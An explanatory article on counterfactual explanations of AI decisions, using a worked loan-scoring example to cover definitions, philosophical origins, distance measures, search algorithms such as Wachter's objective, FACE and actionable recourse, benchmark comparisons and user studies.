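# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions and the problem of choosing which ones to show

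## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's decision is a statement of how the input, or the events before the decision, would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that the bank would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, research that tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. They are appealing partly because a person can use one without understanding how the system works internally. But a single decision usually has a great many counterfactual explanations, so somebody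 has to choose which ones the person sees.

### A lender and an applicant

Most work on counterfactual explanations concerns predictive models. A model is a function that takes a list of features, which are measured properties of a case such as income or age, and returns a prediction. If an organisation approves or refuses a case directly on the basis of the prediction, the prediction amounts to a decision. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the function to past examples, and the result can have millions of internal numbers. A model small enough to work out by hand shows the main ideas just as well.

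Suppose a lender scores every application by this rule:

score = income in thousands + 5 × years in the current job − 10 × late payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns 40 thousand, has been in their job for two years and has made one late payment. Their score is 40 + 10 − 10 = 40, so the lender refuses.

All possible applicants form a space with one dimension for each feature. The model divides that space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, and the border between them is the decision boundary. For this lender, the boundary is the flat surface on which the score is exactly 60; for a neural network, it may be curved and too complex to draw. The applicant's score is 20 points too low. A counterfactual explanation describes a point in the approval region. One such point is the same applicant with 20 thousand more in income, since 60 +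 10 − 10 = 60. Another is the same applicant with four more years in the job, since 40 + 30 − 10 = 60.

### The definition

Let f be the model and x the factual case, the actual input whose decision needs explaining. The contrast outcome y' is the alternative decision that the person compares with the one the model made. A counterfactual is then a case x' that is close to x and on which the model gives the contrast outcome, so that f(x') = y'. This second condition is called validity. Closeness depends on a measure of distance, and different measures pick out different counterfactuals. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) defines the counterfactual as the plausible input nearest to x on which the model's output differs from f(x). The applicant hears the difference between x and x', for instance "20 thousand more income".

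In Wachter and colleagues' verbal definition, some variables take new values while all the others stay constant. The last condition matters because an applicant who raises their income from 40 to 60 thousand may well do so by changing employer, which resets their years in the job to zero. The score then becomes 60 + 0 − 10 = 50, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was still correct, because it concerned an applicant who differed only in income.

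A counterfactual explanation also describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues derive their definition from the philosophy of knowledge, where one test of whether a person knows something is whether they would still believe it if it were false. They adapt this to "If q were false, S would not believe p", and hold that q then explains S's belief in p, however silly that belief is. Their example is someone who finds a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. Similarly, four more years in the job would have changed the lender's decision, but this does not show that long service makes people repay their debts.

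One counterfactual covers only part of what the decision depended on. An applicant who hears only about income might wrongly conclude that years in the job did not count. A counterfactual can show that a feature mattered, but not that it didn't. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, race may still have mattered in a way this counterfactual does not show. Whoever selects the counterfactuals therefore has a good deal of influence over what people believe about a system.

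### Origins

According to *Counterfactual Thinking* (De Brigard, 2025), the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "counterfactual" in 1947 for conditional sentences whose first half is false. A well-known example from David Lewis is "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Lewis judged such sentences by considering, among the possible worlds where the first half is true, those most like the actual one. The requirement that x' be close to x adapts that idea to computation.

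Early AI programs already gave related explanations. An expert system, a program built from hand-written rules, might recommend a tax cut because inflation was high and the country had a trade deficit. Wachter and colleagues point out that one can rewrite this explanation as two counterfactuals: the program would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no trade deficit. People could read these counterfactuals directly from the hand-written rules, but models fitted to data have no such rules.

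For those models the idea goes back at least to March 2011, when Martens and Provost (2011) wrote about how to explain software's classification of text in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. Their main example was screening web pages for companies that do not want their advertisements to appear beside pornography or hate speech. The classifiers that do this treat each distinct word as a feature, which makes tens of thousands of features or even millions. The journal article that followed, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a minimal set of words such that removing all of them changes the predicted class. For one page classified as adult content, the set had six words, including "enter", "adult" and, unexpectedly, "welcome", which was there because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

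Removing words as a way to explain a decision does not extend easily to adding words, or to quantities such as income that can go up or down by any amount. Wachter and colleagues generalised the idea to such quantities and gave it three purposes: to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what would bring a better result in future. They were writing about European data protection law, and they wanted explanations that did not require a company to reveal how its model works or a layperson to follow it. Even a model with few inputs can be hard to follow. One that they tested predicted law students' first-year grades from only three features and had 941 internal weights.

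### Two directions of question

People can ask about changed inputs in two similar-sounding ways. In a what-if query, a person specifies a change and asks what the system would then do. The refused applicant might ask, "What if I earned 50 thousand?" One calculation, 50 + 10 − 10 = 50, gives the answer, which is another refusal. A person who asks "What would have had to change?" specifies the outcome instead of the change. Answering that question requires a search through possible inputs for one that the lender would approve.

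A what-if query computes the model's output for a given input. A counterfactual explanation works in reverse, starting from a desired output and searching for an input that produces it. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, note that "inverse classification" is another name for much the same task. Although each input has only one output, many inputs can produce the same output, so the search has no single answer without a further criterion, such as closeness to the original input.

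A patient applicant could search by hand, trying 50 thousand, then 55, then 60, until the decision changed to approval. This works for one feature, but a person needs an algorithm to search thirty features and their combinations.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, ranks "why" questions as harder than what-if questions. He groups what-if questions with "how" questions, which require simulating a change and checking whether the event still happens, whereas "why" questions require undoing what actually happened and simulating other causes in its place. For a fixed function like the lender's rule, the difference in difficulty is smaller, since both kinds of question only require evaluating f at inputs other than the actual one. A more practical difference is that the person asking picks the change in a what-if query, while in a counterfactual explanation it is picked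 by the explanation provider, meaning whoever generates the counterfactuals and decides which ones the user sees.

### Contrast and selection

Much of the case for counterfactual explanations rests on how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew several lessons for AI. The two most relevant here are that people's explanations are contrastive and that they are selective.

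An explanation is contrastive when it answers "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is something that did not. The literature calls Q the foil, and it is the contrast outcome in the definition above. The person asking often leaves Q unstated, even though the right answer depends on it. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well.

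Even when a lender can only approve or refuse, a refusal can be contrasted with more than one thing. An applicant who asks "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" can be answered with a change in their own figures. If they ask "Why did the lender refuse me and approve my colleague?", the answer has to compare the two applicants. If the colleague has the same income and payment record but has been in the job for six years, the answer is the colleague's longer time in the job.

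A decision is easier to explain when it is contrasted with an alternative. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from pictures. To explain why it labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, one only needs to mention the six legs. A complete explanation of why the picture shows a beetle would also have to mention the eyes, the wings and the absence of a sting.

Some philosophers doubt that all explanations are contrastive. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no hidden contrast and simply express curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the objection of another philosopher, David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and adds that older theories could accommodate them even if they were. The same paper still recommends contrastive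 explanations, on the ground that explaining one particular case is simpler than explaining a whole model. That argument seems stronger, and it does not depend on all explanations being contrastive.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are similar, and writers often conflate them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes them by purpose. A contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes, such as treatment P and treatment Q for a patient, whereas a counterfactual explanation identifies minimal changes to the input that would alter the outcome. The two are distinct when there are several possible outcomes, but the distinction is less clear when there are only two, as in the lender's decision.

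Explanations are also selective. Events have many causes, sometimes infinitely many, and according to Miller people rarely expect to hear them all. They pick one or two, in a biased way, and treat those as the explanation. De Brigard summarises psychological research on which parts of the past people change when they imagine how things could have gone differently. They change unusual events more readily than normal ones, so somebody who has an accident on an unfamiliar route home thinks "if only I had gone the usual way". They also tend to change things that were under someone's control, and later events in a sequence rather than earlier ones.

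Those habits might well lead the lender's applicant to pick the late payment as the cause, because it was unusual and avoidable. But without the late payment the score would be only 50 and the lender would still refuse, so the first cause that comes to mind may not be one that would have changed the decision.

### Neighbouring ideas

Several other kinds of statement about AI decisions resemble counterfactual explanations. The most widely used is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. SHAP and LIME are two well-known methods. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that a feature can have a large importance weight and still make no difference to the decision. This can happen under the lender's rule. A second applicant, with an income of 70 thousand, twelve years in the job and no late payments, scores 70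 + 60 = 130. Income supplies more than half of the points, yet with no income this applicant would score 60 and the lender would still approve. Attribution explains the score, whereas a counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would reverse the decision. No cut in income alone would turn this approval into a refusal, but eight late payments would, since 70 + 60 − 80 = 50.

Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from counterfactual explanations. They are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. For example, a faint pattern that people can't see may make an image classifier give a photograph a different label. One common technique looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial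 Examples*, nonetheless finds two formal differences. First, an adversarial example must be misclassified, as the photograph is when its label changes but what it shows does not, whereas a counterfactual's classification may be correct, as approving an applicant with 60 thousand may be. Second, the two differ in how far they can be from the original input.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and look to meaning for the difference. "20 thousand more in income" explains something because people know what income is. A list of small changes to several thousand pixels meets the same formal definition but explains nothing. On either view, the definition does not by itself guarantee an explanation, and it needs a further condition on which changes make sense.

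A semifactual describes a change to the input that would not have changed the outcome. It usually begins with "even if", as in "even if you had never paid late, the lender would have refused you". *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) compares it with a factual explanation, which for a refused loan would be that an earlier customer with the same profile asked for the same amount and was also refused. A good semifactual makes the largest change that leaves the result the same, whereas a good counterfactual makes the smallest change that alters it. The lender might tell the applicant, for example, "even if you had earned 59 thousand, we would have refused you".

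In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) describe how a semifactual prompts people to look for other reasons behind a decision. If a bank refuses a loan of $70,000 and would have refused $10,000 too, the amount was probably not the main obstacle, so the customer starts to look for another, perhaps a poor credit score. Aryal and Keane examined about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight existing methods. In 89% of them, as the altered feature moved further from its actual value, it contributed less to keeping the outcome the same, while some other feature that the semifactual didn't mention contributed more. A semifactual can also be good news, since someone whose $20,000 loan was approved may be glad to learn that $65,000 would have been approved too.

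*Prefactual thoughts* (Epstude, Scholl and Roese, 2016) defines a prefactual as an if-then proposition that links an action to a future outcome. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* contrasts it with a counterfactual, using the example of a traveller who reaches the station five minutes after the train has left. The counterfactual begins "If I hadn't gotten caught in that traffic jam" and concludes that the traveller would have been on time. The prefactual is that if the traveller leaves home earlier next time, they will catch the train. The two differ in tense, and the prefactual also changes something the traveller can control, the departure time, rather than the traffic.

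The applicant can easily turn the counterfactual "with six years in the job the lender would have approved you" into the prefactual "if you stay another four years, the lender will approve you". The prefactual also assumes that the lender will keep the same rule and that the applicant won't pay late again. Other things will also change. If the applicant's pay rises by 5 thousand a year, two more years are enough, since 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.

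Karimi and colleagues build their survey around this gap. "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" is a question about the model alone, while "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" is about the world and requires knowing how a change in one feature affects the others. Recourse, a course of action by which a person can obtain a better decision later, depends on the answer to the second question. Researchers differ on whether a counterfactual explanation serves to explain a decision, to advise the person affected, or both. Verma and colleagues treat it mainly as advice and write that it does not explicitly answer the "why" of a decision. Wachter and colleagues include both understanding and advice among the purposes of a counterfactual explanation.

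### Systems that act

The lender makes a single decision about each application. Other systems act step by step, and each step affects what comes next. Many of them are built with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) set out the vocabulary of reinforcement learning in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. A state is the situation as the system observes it at one moment. For a driverless taxi, this might be its position, the traffic around it and whether a passenger is on board. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as braking or turning left. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and may return a reward, a number that designers use to mark good and bad results. The policy is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. A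 trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is normally between 0 and 1. If the taxi earns nothing for two steps and 10 on the third, and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An action that looks pointless on its own, such as driving away from the destination, can therefore be right if it leads to rewards later.

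Counterfactual explanations of such a system can answer two kinds of question. A counterfactual state shows how the state would have had to differ for the policy to choose another action, such as what would have had to be different about the street for the taxi to brake. A counterfactual action sequence shows which actions would have had to change for the journey to end differently, for example with the passenger arriving on time.

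A policy is a function from states to actions, much as the lender's rule is a function from applications to decisions. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the definition of a counterfactual explanation should nevertheless change for policies, because an action can also depend on the system's goals and plans. If a taxi turns left to collect a passenger, saying that it would have turned right to collect a different passenger may be more informative than citing any change to the traffic.

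## Closeness: measuring the smallest change

A counterfactual has to be close to the factual case, but the definition does not specify how to measure this. It is not obvious whether earning 20 thousand more is a bigger change for the refused applicant than staying in the job for four more years. Whoever computes the explanation has to settle such comparisons in advance.

### The most similar worlds

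Lewis judged sentences of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so" by the most similar worlds where A holds, because requiring B to hold in every possible situation where A holds would be too strict. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room, even though a struck match would not light in a room without oxygen. The philosopher Stalnaker (1968) proposed a similar test. As Zucchi summarises it in *Language and logic*, the test selects the world where A is true that differs least from the actual world, and the sentence is true if B is true there. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie as most similar, in which case B must be true in all of them.

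By this test, "if you had earned more, we would have approved you" is false for the lender's applicant. In the nearest worlds where they earned more, they earned only slightly more, and the lender still refuses. "If you had earned 60 thousand, we would have approved you" is true, because the nearest world where they earned that much keeps the two years and the one late payment unchanged. Adding a condition can make the sentence false again. If the applicant had earned 60 thousand but also had a second late payment, the score would be 60 + 10 − 20 = 50, and the lender would refuse.

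Stalnaker and Lewis start from a given A and ask whether B would follow, as in a what-if query. The machine-learning definition of a counterfactual explanation also uses similarity, but it starts from B, the contrast outcome, and looks for the nearest A. To find it, a program needs a number for how far apart two cases are, whereas the philosophers relied on a judgement of overall similarity.

That judgement proved hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button for launching nuclear missiles and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles is much more like the actual world, which had no such war. Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity, with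 avoiding even a small breach of the laws of nature mattering more than approximate resemblance between events. The problem doesn't arise for a classifier, because the search may change only the input, and the fixed model then computes the result.

Michael Morreau argued in 2010, using a theorem about combining voters' rankings, that every way of combining different respects of similarity into one overall ranking has problems. A numerical distance avoids this difficulty only by fixing how much each feature counts relative to the others, such as how many years in a job equal one late payment. The model does not determine these weights, so a person has to choose them.

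### Nearest and sparsest

Suppose that an extra 5 thousand of income, an extra year in the job and the removal of a late payment each count as one step. The applicant needs 20 more points. Each step in income or time in the job adds 5 points, and removing the applicant's only late payment adds 10. Two steps can therefore add at most 15 points, so every counterfactual takes at least three. Three steps are enough only if one of them removes the late payment.

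| Change | Features changed | Steps | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment, 10 thousand more income | 2 | 3 | 2.24 |
| No late payment, 2 more years | 2 | 3 | 2.24 |
| No late payment, 5 thousand more income, 1 more year | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 10 thousand more income, 2 more years | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 20 thousand more income | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 more years | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Proximity is how small the total change is, and sparsity is how few features change. In this example, the three nearest counterfactuals take three steps and all remove the late payment, but each changes at least two features. The sparsest counterfactuals change only income or only time in the job, but take four steps. An applicant might well prefer one of these, since a single change is easier to remember and plan for.

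The last column shows a further disagreement. Adding up the steps gives the Manhattan, or L1, distance. The Euclidean, or L2, distance squares the steps for each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. Squaring makes a second step in the same feature add more than a first step in another, so spreading a change across features gives a smaller distance. Of the three tied counterfactuals, the one that changes all three features is therefore the closest by Euclidean distance, even though it is the least sparse in the table.

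### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a problem of the kind that machine-learning software already solves. Their program looks for the x' that minimises

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The first term is a penalty for missing the target y', and the second is the distance from the factual case x. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The algorithm is the same one that adjusts a model's weights in training, but here the weights stay fixed and it adjusts the input.

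The lender's rule shows what λ does. Suppose the target score is 60, only income can change, and s is the number of income steps. The score is then 40 + 5s, and the quantity to minimise is λ(5s − 20)² + s. Setting its derivative to zero gives s = 4 − 1/(50λ). If λ is 0.01, the minimum is at two steps, an income of 50 thousand, which the lender would refuse, because staying close matters more than reaching the target. Raising λ to 0.1 moves the minimum to 59 thousand, and raising it to 1 moves it to 59.9 thousand. Wachter and colleagues likewise solve for x', increase λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to the target. A small gap can remain. When they asked what would give a person a diabetes risk score of 0.5, their counterfactuals had scores of 0.51.

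For a neural network, no such simple formula gives the minimum. The algorithm calculates how a tiny adjustment to each feature would affect the total, shifts all the features slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. It can get stuck at a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other stopping points can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

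For the distance they suggest

d(x, x') = Σ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k varies in the data. If five applicants earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 thousand, the median is 40. The incomes differ from it by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 60, and the median of those differences is 10. An income change of 20 thousand then counts as 2. Replacing the top income with a million would leave the result at 10, so a few extreme cases have little influence. The absolute differences also tend to leave most features unchanged, which makes the counterfactual easier to put into words. But if more than half the applicants have no late payments, the median absolute deviation for late payments is zero and the formula divides by zero. The programmer then has to choose another scale for that feature.

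### Other ways to search

Wachter's method needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A decision tree's output stays constant and then jumps, so small changes to the input don't show the algorithm which way to search. Even for smooth models, the method does not guarantee that the counterfactual it finds is the nearest.

Integer programming can give that proof. The programmer writes the model and the permitted changes as equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for the whole-number solution with the smallest total change. If a is the number of income steps, b the number of years and c the number of late payments removed, the lender's problem is to minimise a + b + c while keeping 5a + 5b + 10c at least 20 and c at most 1. The solver divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. When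 no groups are left, the best solution found is optimal. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) warn that computing time can grow exponentially with large datasets or deep networks.

Evolutionary search does not guarantee the smallest change, but it requires only the ability to query the model. It starts with a population of altered cases, scores each for validity and distance, and discards the worst. It then makes new candidates by combining features of the survivors and changing a few at random. Suppose two candidates are approved, one with an income of 55 thousand and no late payments, and the other with five years in the job and no late payments. The search might move towards a candidate with smaller changes to both income and years in the job. Over many rounds the population usually gets closer to the factual case, but this takes a great many queries.

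A program can also search real past cases for the one most similar to the applicant's that the model approved, known as the nearest unlike neighbour. Suppose this neighbour has 55 thousand in income, three years in the job and no late payments. Copying the whole record changes three features and takes five steps. The NICE method then looks for combinations of the two records that change fewer features. For instance, keeping the applicant's own two years in the job gives a score of 55 + 10 = 65, with two features changed and four steps. Three steps would be enough, but only by using a value found in neither record. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026) criticise NICE for the same reason in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, arguing that relying on a neighbour may miss better counterfactuals elsewhere.

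One method trains a reinforcement-learning policy to search for counterfactuals. The state contains the case's current feature values and the model's predicted class, and each action raises or lowers one feature by a fixed amount. If the class changes, the policy earns 10 points, minus penalties for the number of features altered and the distance travelled. If it runs out of steps, it loses one point. Including the predicted class in the state produced significantly more valid counterfactuals across seven datasets than leaving it out. Once trained, the policy can handle new cases without starting a fresh search for each. The method explains an ordinary classifier, which is a different task from explaining the choices of a learned policy, such as one that drives a taxi.

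Text is harder, because a news article has no short list of quantities to adjust, and most random edits to it produce nonsense. A language model can make readable edits instead. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a system in which a language model rewrites a text and the classifier checks whether the text's label has changed to the intended one. If it hasn't, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a set limit. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced it, or the language model's written critique of its own attempt. The process stops at the first success, because further rewriting sometimes undid a valid edit.

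In one test by Wang and colleagues, the Llama 3.3 model edited news articles so that a classifier would assign them a different topic. With written critiques, it succeeded for 90% of the articles, compared with 42% for a method that asks only once. The score for similarity to the original, which is based on numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Across all their tests, they report a 78.8% relative gain in validity over earlier methods, with a loss of about 5% in similarity. The editing models were much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026, so newer ones may fail less often. But the procedure never compares its first success with other possible edits, so it cannot show that the edit was the smallest possible. Three people who rated the edits of ten articles preferred iFlip's to those of two earlier methods, but a study this small is weak evidence.

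### Whether the nearest explains best

All of these methods treat a smaller change as a better explanation, other things being equal. How reasonable that is depends on how the distance is measured, and the units of the features can decide the result. Wachter and colleagues showed this with their small network for predicting law students' grades. For one student with a college grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48, they used three different distances to find what would have made the network's prediction merely average. Using plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so an exam change big enough to matter added a lot to the distance. After they divided each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation, the grade average became 3.5 and the exam score 33.1. With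 the distance based on median absolute deviations, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, to 32.4.

The nearest counterfactual in the lender's example also depends on how income is scaled. If 10 thousand of income counts as one step instead of 5 thousand, a raise of 20 thousand takes only two steps and ties for nearest with a raise of 10 thousand and no late payment. Scaling by the spread in the data makes the choice look less arbitrary, but the result then depends on whose data the lender uses. Adding applicants with widely varying incomes would make the same raise count as a smaller change, even though it would be no easier for this applicant to get.

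Categories raise a similar problem, since there is no natural distance between renting a home and owning one. Wachter and colleagues' data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and their first search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They corrected this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer result. The lender's late payments need a similar limit, because the nearest point in Euclidean distance would otherwise give the applicant minus one third of a late payment.

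Even after impossible values are ruled out, someone must decide how much a change of category counts. Gower distance, a common solution, divides each numerical difference by the feature's full range and counts any change of category as 1. If incomes range from 0 to 200 thousand, a raise of 20 thousand counts as 0.1, a tenth as much as moving from renting to owning. *FlowCF* (2026), which evaluates a method for data with both numbers and categories, avoids this decision when it reports results. It counts changed categories and changed numbers separately and measures proximity only for the numbers. That makes the comparison clearer, but a program that must return one nearest case still has to weigh the two types of change against each other.

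The premise that closer counterfactuals explain better fails most clearly for images, where an adversarial example can be extremely close to the original and still explain nothing. According to Wachter and colleagues, such images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is. Preferring sparse changes would not solve this, because researchers have fooled image classifiers by altering a single pixel.

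The nearest counterfactual is a reasonable default for a table of a few meaningful features measured on a defensible scale. Wachter and colleagues claimed no more than this, and wrote that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, since its relevance also depends on whether a person can change the feature and how likely the change is.

### How the methods compare

For a long time, researchers tested their methods on different data, models and measures, which made the results hard to compare. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods under the same conditions on 18 datasets, 13 for predicting classes and five for predicting numbers. Ten of the methods explain individual cases, and the other four look for changes that work for groups or for everyone. The researchers split each dataset into five parts, then repeatedly trained on some parts and tested on the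 rest. They measured validity, distance, the share of features changed, computing time and how typical the counterfactuals were of the data.

No method was best on every measure. Of the seven methods for individual cases in the main comparison on classifiers, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, while DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals at once, changed the fewest features. Average computing times ranged from 11.7 seconds for C-CHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP. Looking for one fixed change for a whole population worked badly. On census data about income, a method called AReS succeeded for only 17% of people. Wachter's method is missing from the main comparison on classifiers. When the task was to raise a numerical prediction by 20% of its range, it was about as accurate as its only competitor, produced more typical cases and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 69.5 for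 the competitor.

Ahmed and colleagues included Wachter's method in their classifier tests, which covered 27 methods and up to 50 unfavourable decisions per dataset. On credit data with 20 features and a linear model, it reached an average Euclidean distance of 0.128 but changed 7.7 features. CoGS, another method, changed only one feature, at a distance of 0.331. Both found a valid counterfactual in every case, so the conflict between proximity and sparsity in the lender's example also occurs in real data. It did not occur on data about criminal defendants, again with a linear model, where both methods changed one feature at almost equal distances, 0.162 and 0.169. With neural networks, Wachter's method found a valid counterfactual in only 70% of the credit cases and 74% of the defendants' cases.

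Failures to find valid counterfactuals can distort comparisons of distance. *FlowCF*, for example, averages distance only over valid counterfactuals, so a method that fails on the difficult cases may appear to produce closer counterfactuals than one that solves them.

In Furman and colleagues' results, CADEX, which adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, produced the counterfactuals closest to the original cases. But they were less typical of the data than those of C-CHVAE and PPCEF, which use a learned model of what real cases look like. *PAR* (2026), which tests a method for generating recourse on three datasets, also reports that making counterfactuals more plausible often means moving further from the person's actual situation.

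## Plausible and achievable changes

The three nearest counterfactuals for the refused applicant all remove the late payment, which has already happened. They describe the lender's rule correctly and could show an applicant whose record is wrong that it is worth disputing, but they are useless as advice to someone who did pay late.

Researchers have therefore added further conditions to closeness. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles cases that really occur, and actionable if the person can bring it about. It should also account for causality, meaning the effects that one change has on other features, and be robust, meaning that it still works later. In the lender's case, a counterfactual can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Removing the late payment is plausible, since many applicants have none, but not actionable. Moving to a job that pays 60 thousand may be actionable,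 but it resets the years in the job, and the advice doesn't account for that effect. An income of exactly 60 thousand isn't robust, because even a slight tightening of the rule would lead to a refusal again.

### Staying close to real cases

A search for the smallest change that would alter a decision can end at a combination of features that hardly anybody has. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of an insurer that advises a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. They also warn that models tend to be less reliable where there is little data. A loan applicant who acquires such a rare combination of features and is approved may run a high risk of defaulting.

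Their method, also called FACE, returns only real cases, and it requires a chain of other real cases leading there. The program treats each past case as a point and links any two that lie within a chosen distance of each other. Each link has a cost:

cost = −log p(midpoint) × d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is the distance between the two cases, and p is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how densely the data fill the space halfway between them. A link of length 1 has a weight of 0.69 where the density is 0.5, and a weight of 3.0, over four times as much, in a nearly empty region where the density is 0.05. A standard route-finding algorithm then looks for the route with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a case that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region. The algorithm may pick a case that is further away in a straight line than another approved case, if only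 the further one is linked to the applicant by an unbroken chain of similar people.

Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrated FACE on artificial data and on two images of a handwritten zero, which it turned into an eight through a series of real zeros. They did not test whether people could follow such a path. People may not be able to, because the cases along it are different people rather than stages in one person's life. For example, the data probably include many people who closely resemble the lender's applicant but have no late payments, so FACE would readily move from the applicant's record to one of theirs. To prevent this, the programmer has to forbid links that lower the number of late payments. FACE allows such rules, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of which changes are possible essential.

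### Learning from close and from plausible counterfactuals

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found that the closest counterfactuals taught people more about a system than plausible ones did, contrary to what they had expected. In their online game, players kept a zoo of aliens and had to work out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model calculated how much the number of aliens would grow or shrink. One plant drove the growth, but only when the amounts of two others met certain conditions.

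Kuhl and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactuals in a game. After every second round, players saw which choices would have given better results. The "closest" group saw the counterfactuals nearest to what they had chosen, while the "plausible" group saw only combinations that appeared in the model's training data, which were often further away. The researchers recruited 100 people and excluded 26, mostly for repetitive or inattentive answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

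The closest group did better as the game went on, but its lead over the other group was statistically significant only in the last two rounds, at 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. There was no significant difference across the game as a whole. The two groups rated the explanations about equally, and the closest group was no better at naming the plants that mattered.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility could not help in an alien zoo because nobody has a sense of what is likely there, while a small change is easy to compare with what one has just tried. That seems right, and it limits how far the result applies. Loan applicants know roughly what people earn and how long they stay in a job. They may also want advice they can act on, which is a different aim from learning a hidden rule.

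Later work suggests that closeness is an imperfect guide to what people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 crowd-workers in which the counterfactual people preferred matched the one selected by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. The zoo experiment measured learning, so this result doesn't contradict it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a similar gap in a study by Wang and Yin, where counterfactuals helped people predict an AI system's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident.

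### Changes the person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes a person can make. Their method applies to linear models, which add up weighted features as the lender's rule does. The programmer lists the permitted changes to each feature. For the lender's applicant, income and years in the job can go up, but the late payment can't be removed. An integer-programming solver then finds the smallest permitted change that leads to approval. Because the late payment has to stay, approval takes four steps instead of three.

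To give people a choice, the program rules out the combination of features it has just changed and searches again. The applicant would receive three options: changing income alone, years alone, or some of each. Ustun and colleagues call such a list a flipset.

The solver can also prove that no permitted change would work. Suppose the applicant could earn at most 10 thousand more and wait at most one year. Together, these changes would add only 15 of the 20 points needed, so the applicant has no recourse. If a method without such a proof finds no counterfactual, one may still exist.

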